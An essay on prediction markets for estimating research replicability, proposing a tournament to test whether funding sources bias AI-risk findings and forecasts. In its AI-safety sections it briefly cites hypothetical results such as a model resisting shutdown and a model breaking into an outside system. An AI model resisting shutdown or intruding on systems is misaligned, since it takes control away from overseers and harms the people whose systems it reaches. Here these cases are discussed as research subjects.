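*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment by economists in Stockholm. They gave psychologists $100 each to trade contracts on 44 published psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. Trading took place in two two-week rounds, with 47 people in the first and 45 in the second, and nobody could bet on a replication they were working on.

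If any price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 29 of the 41 finished replications, or 71%. The average answer in a survey of the same people before trading was right about 23 of 40, or 58%. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about the 25 studies that failed to replicate, or 61% of the 41, only four fewer than the market.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this project with three similar ones, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. The markets' accuracy ranged from 61% for economics experiments to 86% for social science papers from *Science* and *Nature*. Overall, traders overestimated how many findings would replicate. Their average price implied 63%, but only 49% did, a difference too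 large to explain by chance.

Later projects suggest that trading may add little. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a market was right 69% of the time and a survey 72%. The market's opening prices, which the organisers set from the original studies' p-values alone, were right 76% of the time. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, traders priced 41 experiments, and researchers then tried to replicate 26 of them. Market prices and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.90, so a survey would have given much the same information.

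A version for AI safety could test whether funding affects findings. It would need both alarming results, such as a model resisting shutdown, and reassuring ones, such as a safeguard that blocks most attacks, from grantees and companies alike. If grantees exaggerate, their alarming findings should replicate less often than companies' do. If companies play down danger, their reassuring findings should replicate less often than grantees' do. The traders' excessive trust wouldn't matter much for these comparisons as long as it applied equally to every funder's work.

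AI experiments also pose problems that psychology experiments don't. Companies retire old models, so the organisers would need open-weight models or a promise of continued access. Rerunning the original code on the same model would nearly always give the same answer, so traders would learn little from betting on it. The replication should test whether the result holds under reasonable changes, such as new wording in the instructions. The organisers would have to set the criterion for success before trading starts.

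The number of replications needed is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of telling a 40% replication rate from a 60% one, the organisers would need about 95 replications for each funder. The total of about 190 is nearly twice the number in Gordon and colleagues' whole data set. Dreber and colleagues suggest saving money by opening markets on many studies and then repeating a random selection of them. This would reduce the cost of obtaining market prices, but comparing the funders' replication rates would still require all 190 replications.

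Even if every experiment replicated, the results would be only limited evidence about the risk of extinction. A model might reliably resist shutdown in the laboratory and still pose no threat to humanity.

### A study someone could run

A single tournament could combine most of these ideas.

The organisers write 200 yes-or-no questions about AI harms, each with roughly a 20% chance of resolving yes within six to 18 months. Examples are whether a regulator will force a company to withdraw a model, or whether a company will admit that its model broke into an outside system. They add 40 control questions of similar difficulty about aircraft accidents, food recalls and wildfires. Each participant forecasts 40 of the AI questions and all the controls, and earns prizes for accuracy. The organisers assign the AI questions so that each group forecasts all 200 equally often.

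Three groups take part: safety researchers who get most of their income from philanthropies, AI company staff, and academics who study AI without money from either source. Traders from outside the field bet on the 200 AI questions. Dreber and colleagues had roughly two traders for each study, so the same ratio here would require about 400 traders and $40,000 in stakes.

Each participant's score is the average probability they gave to AI harms minus the average they gave to control harms. If these scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, which a pilot would need to check, a study with 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Recruiting that many looks possible, since LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 57 industry professionals, 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. With 60 people in each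 group, the study could reliably detect differences of about six points or more.

To test whether funding influences forecasts, the organisers also recruit 100 people who narrowly win AI safety grants and 100 who narrowly miss out. All 200 make forecasts before the funder decides and answer new questions a year later. This part covers only grants because AI companies probably wouldn't share their lists of job applicants.

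The organisers should publish in advance what would count against each hypothesis. In this table, "under five points" means that the whole 95% confidence interval is below five:

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People with different funders see AI risk differently | The groups' scores differ by under five points |
| Grantees overestimate AI harms | The harms happen at least as often as grantees forecast |
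| Company staff underestimate AI harms | The harms happen no more often than staff forecast |
| The market is complacent | The harms happen no more often than prices implied |
| Worried people seek out the work | Before the decision, applicants score under five points above the academics |
| Grants change people's minds | Winners' scores rise by under five points more than those of applicants who missed out |
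| Mismatched questions explain the gap | Grantees and the market still differ by over five points on identical questions |

The comparisons between groups don't depend on how AI turns out, because the outcomes cancel out, just as a market price does. The three rows about how often harms happen do depend on it, and recruiting more people wouldn't make them more precise. With 200 independent questions, luck alone could easily move the share of harms that happen by almost six percentage points in either direction. With 40, it could move the share by nearly 13 points, which would hide all but the largest biases. AI events also tend to cluster, so the real margin of error would be wider.

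The organisers should also ask everyone for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without scoring the answers. If grantees and company staff agree about the next 18 months but disagree widely about 2100, a general habit of alarm or reassurance can't be the reason. They might have different theories about very capable AI, or they might be biased only when nobody can check their answers.
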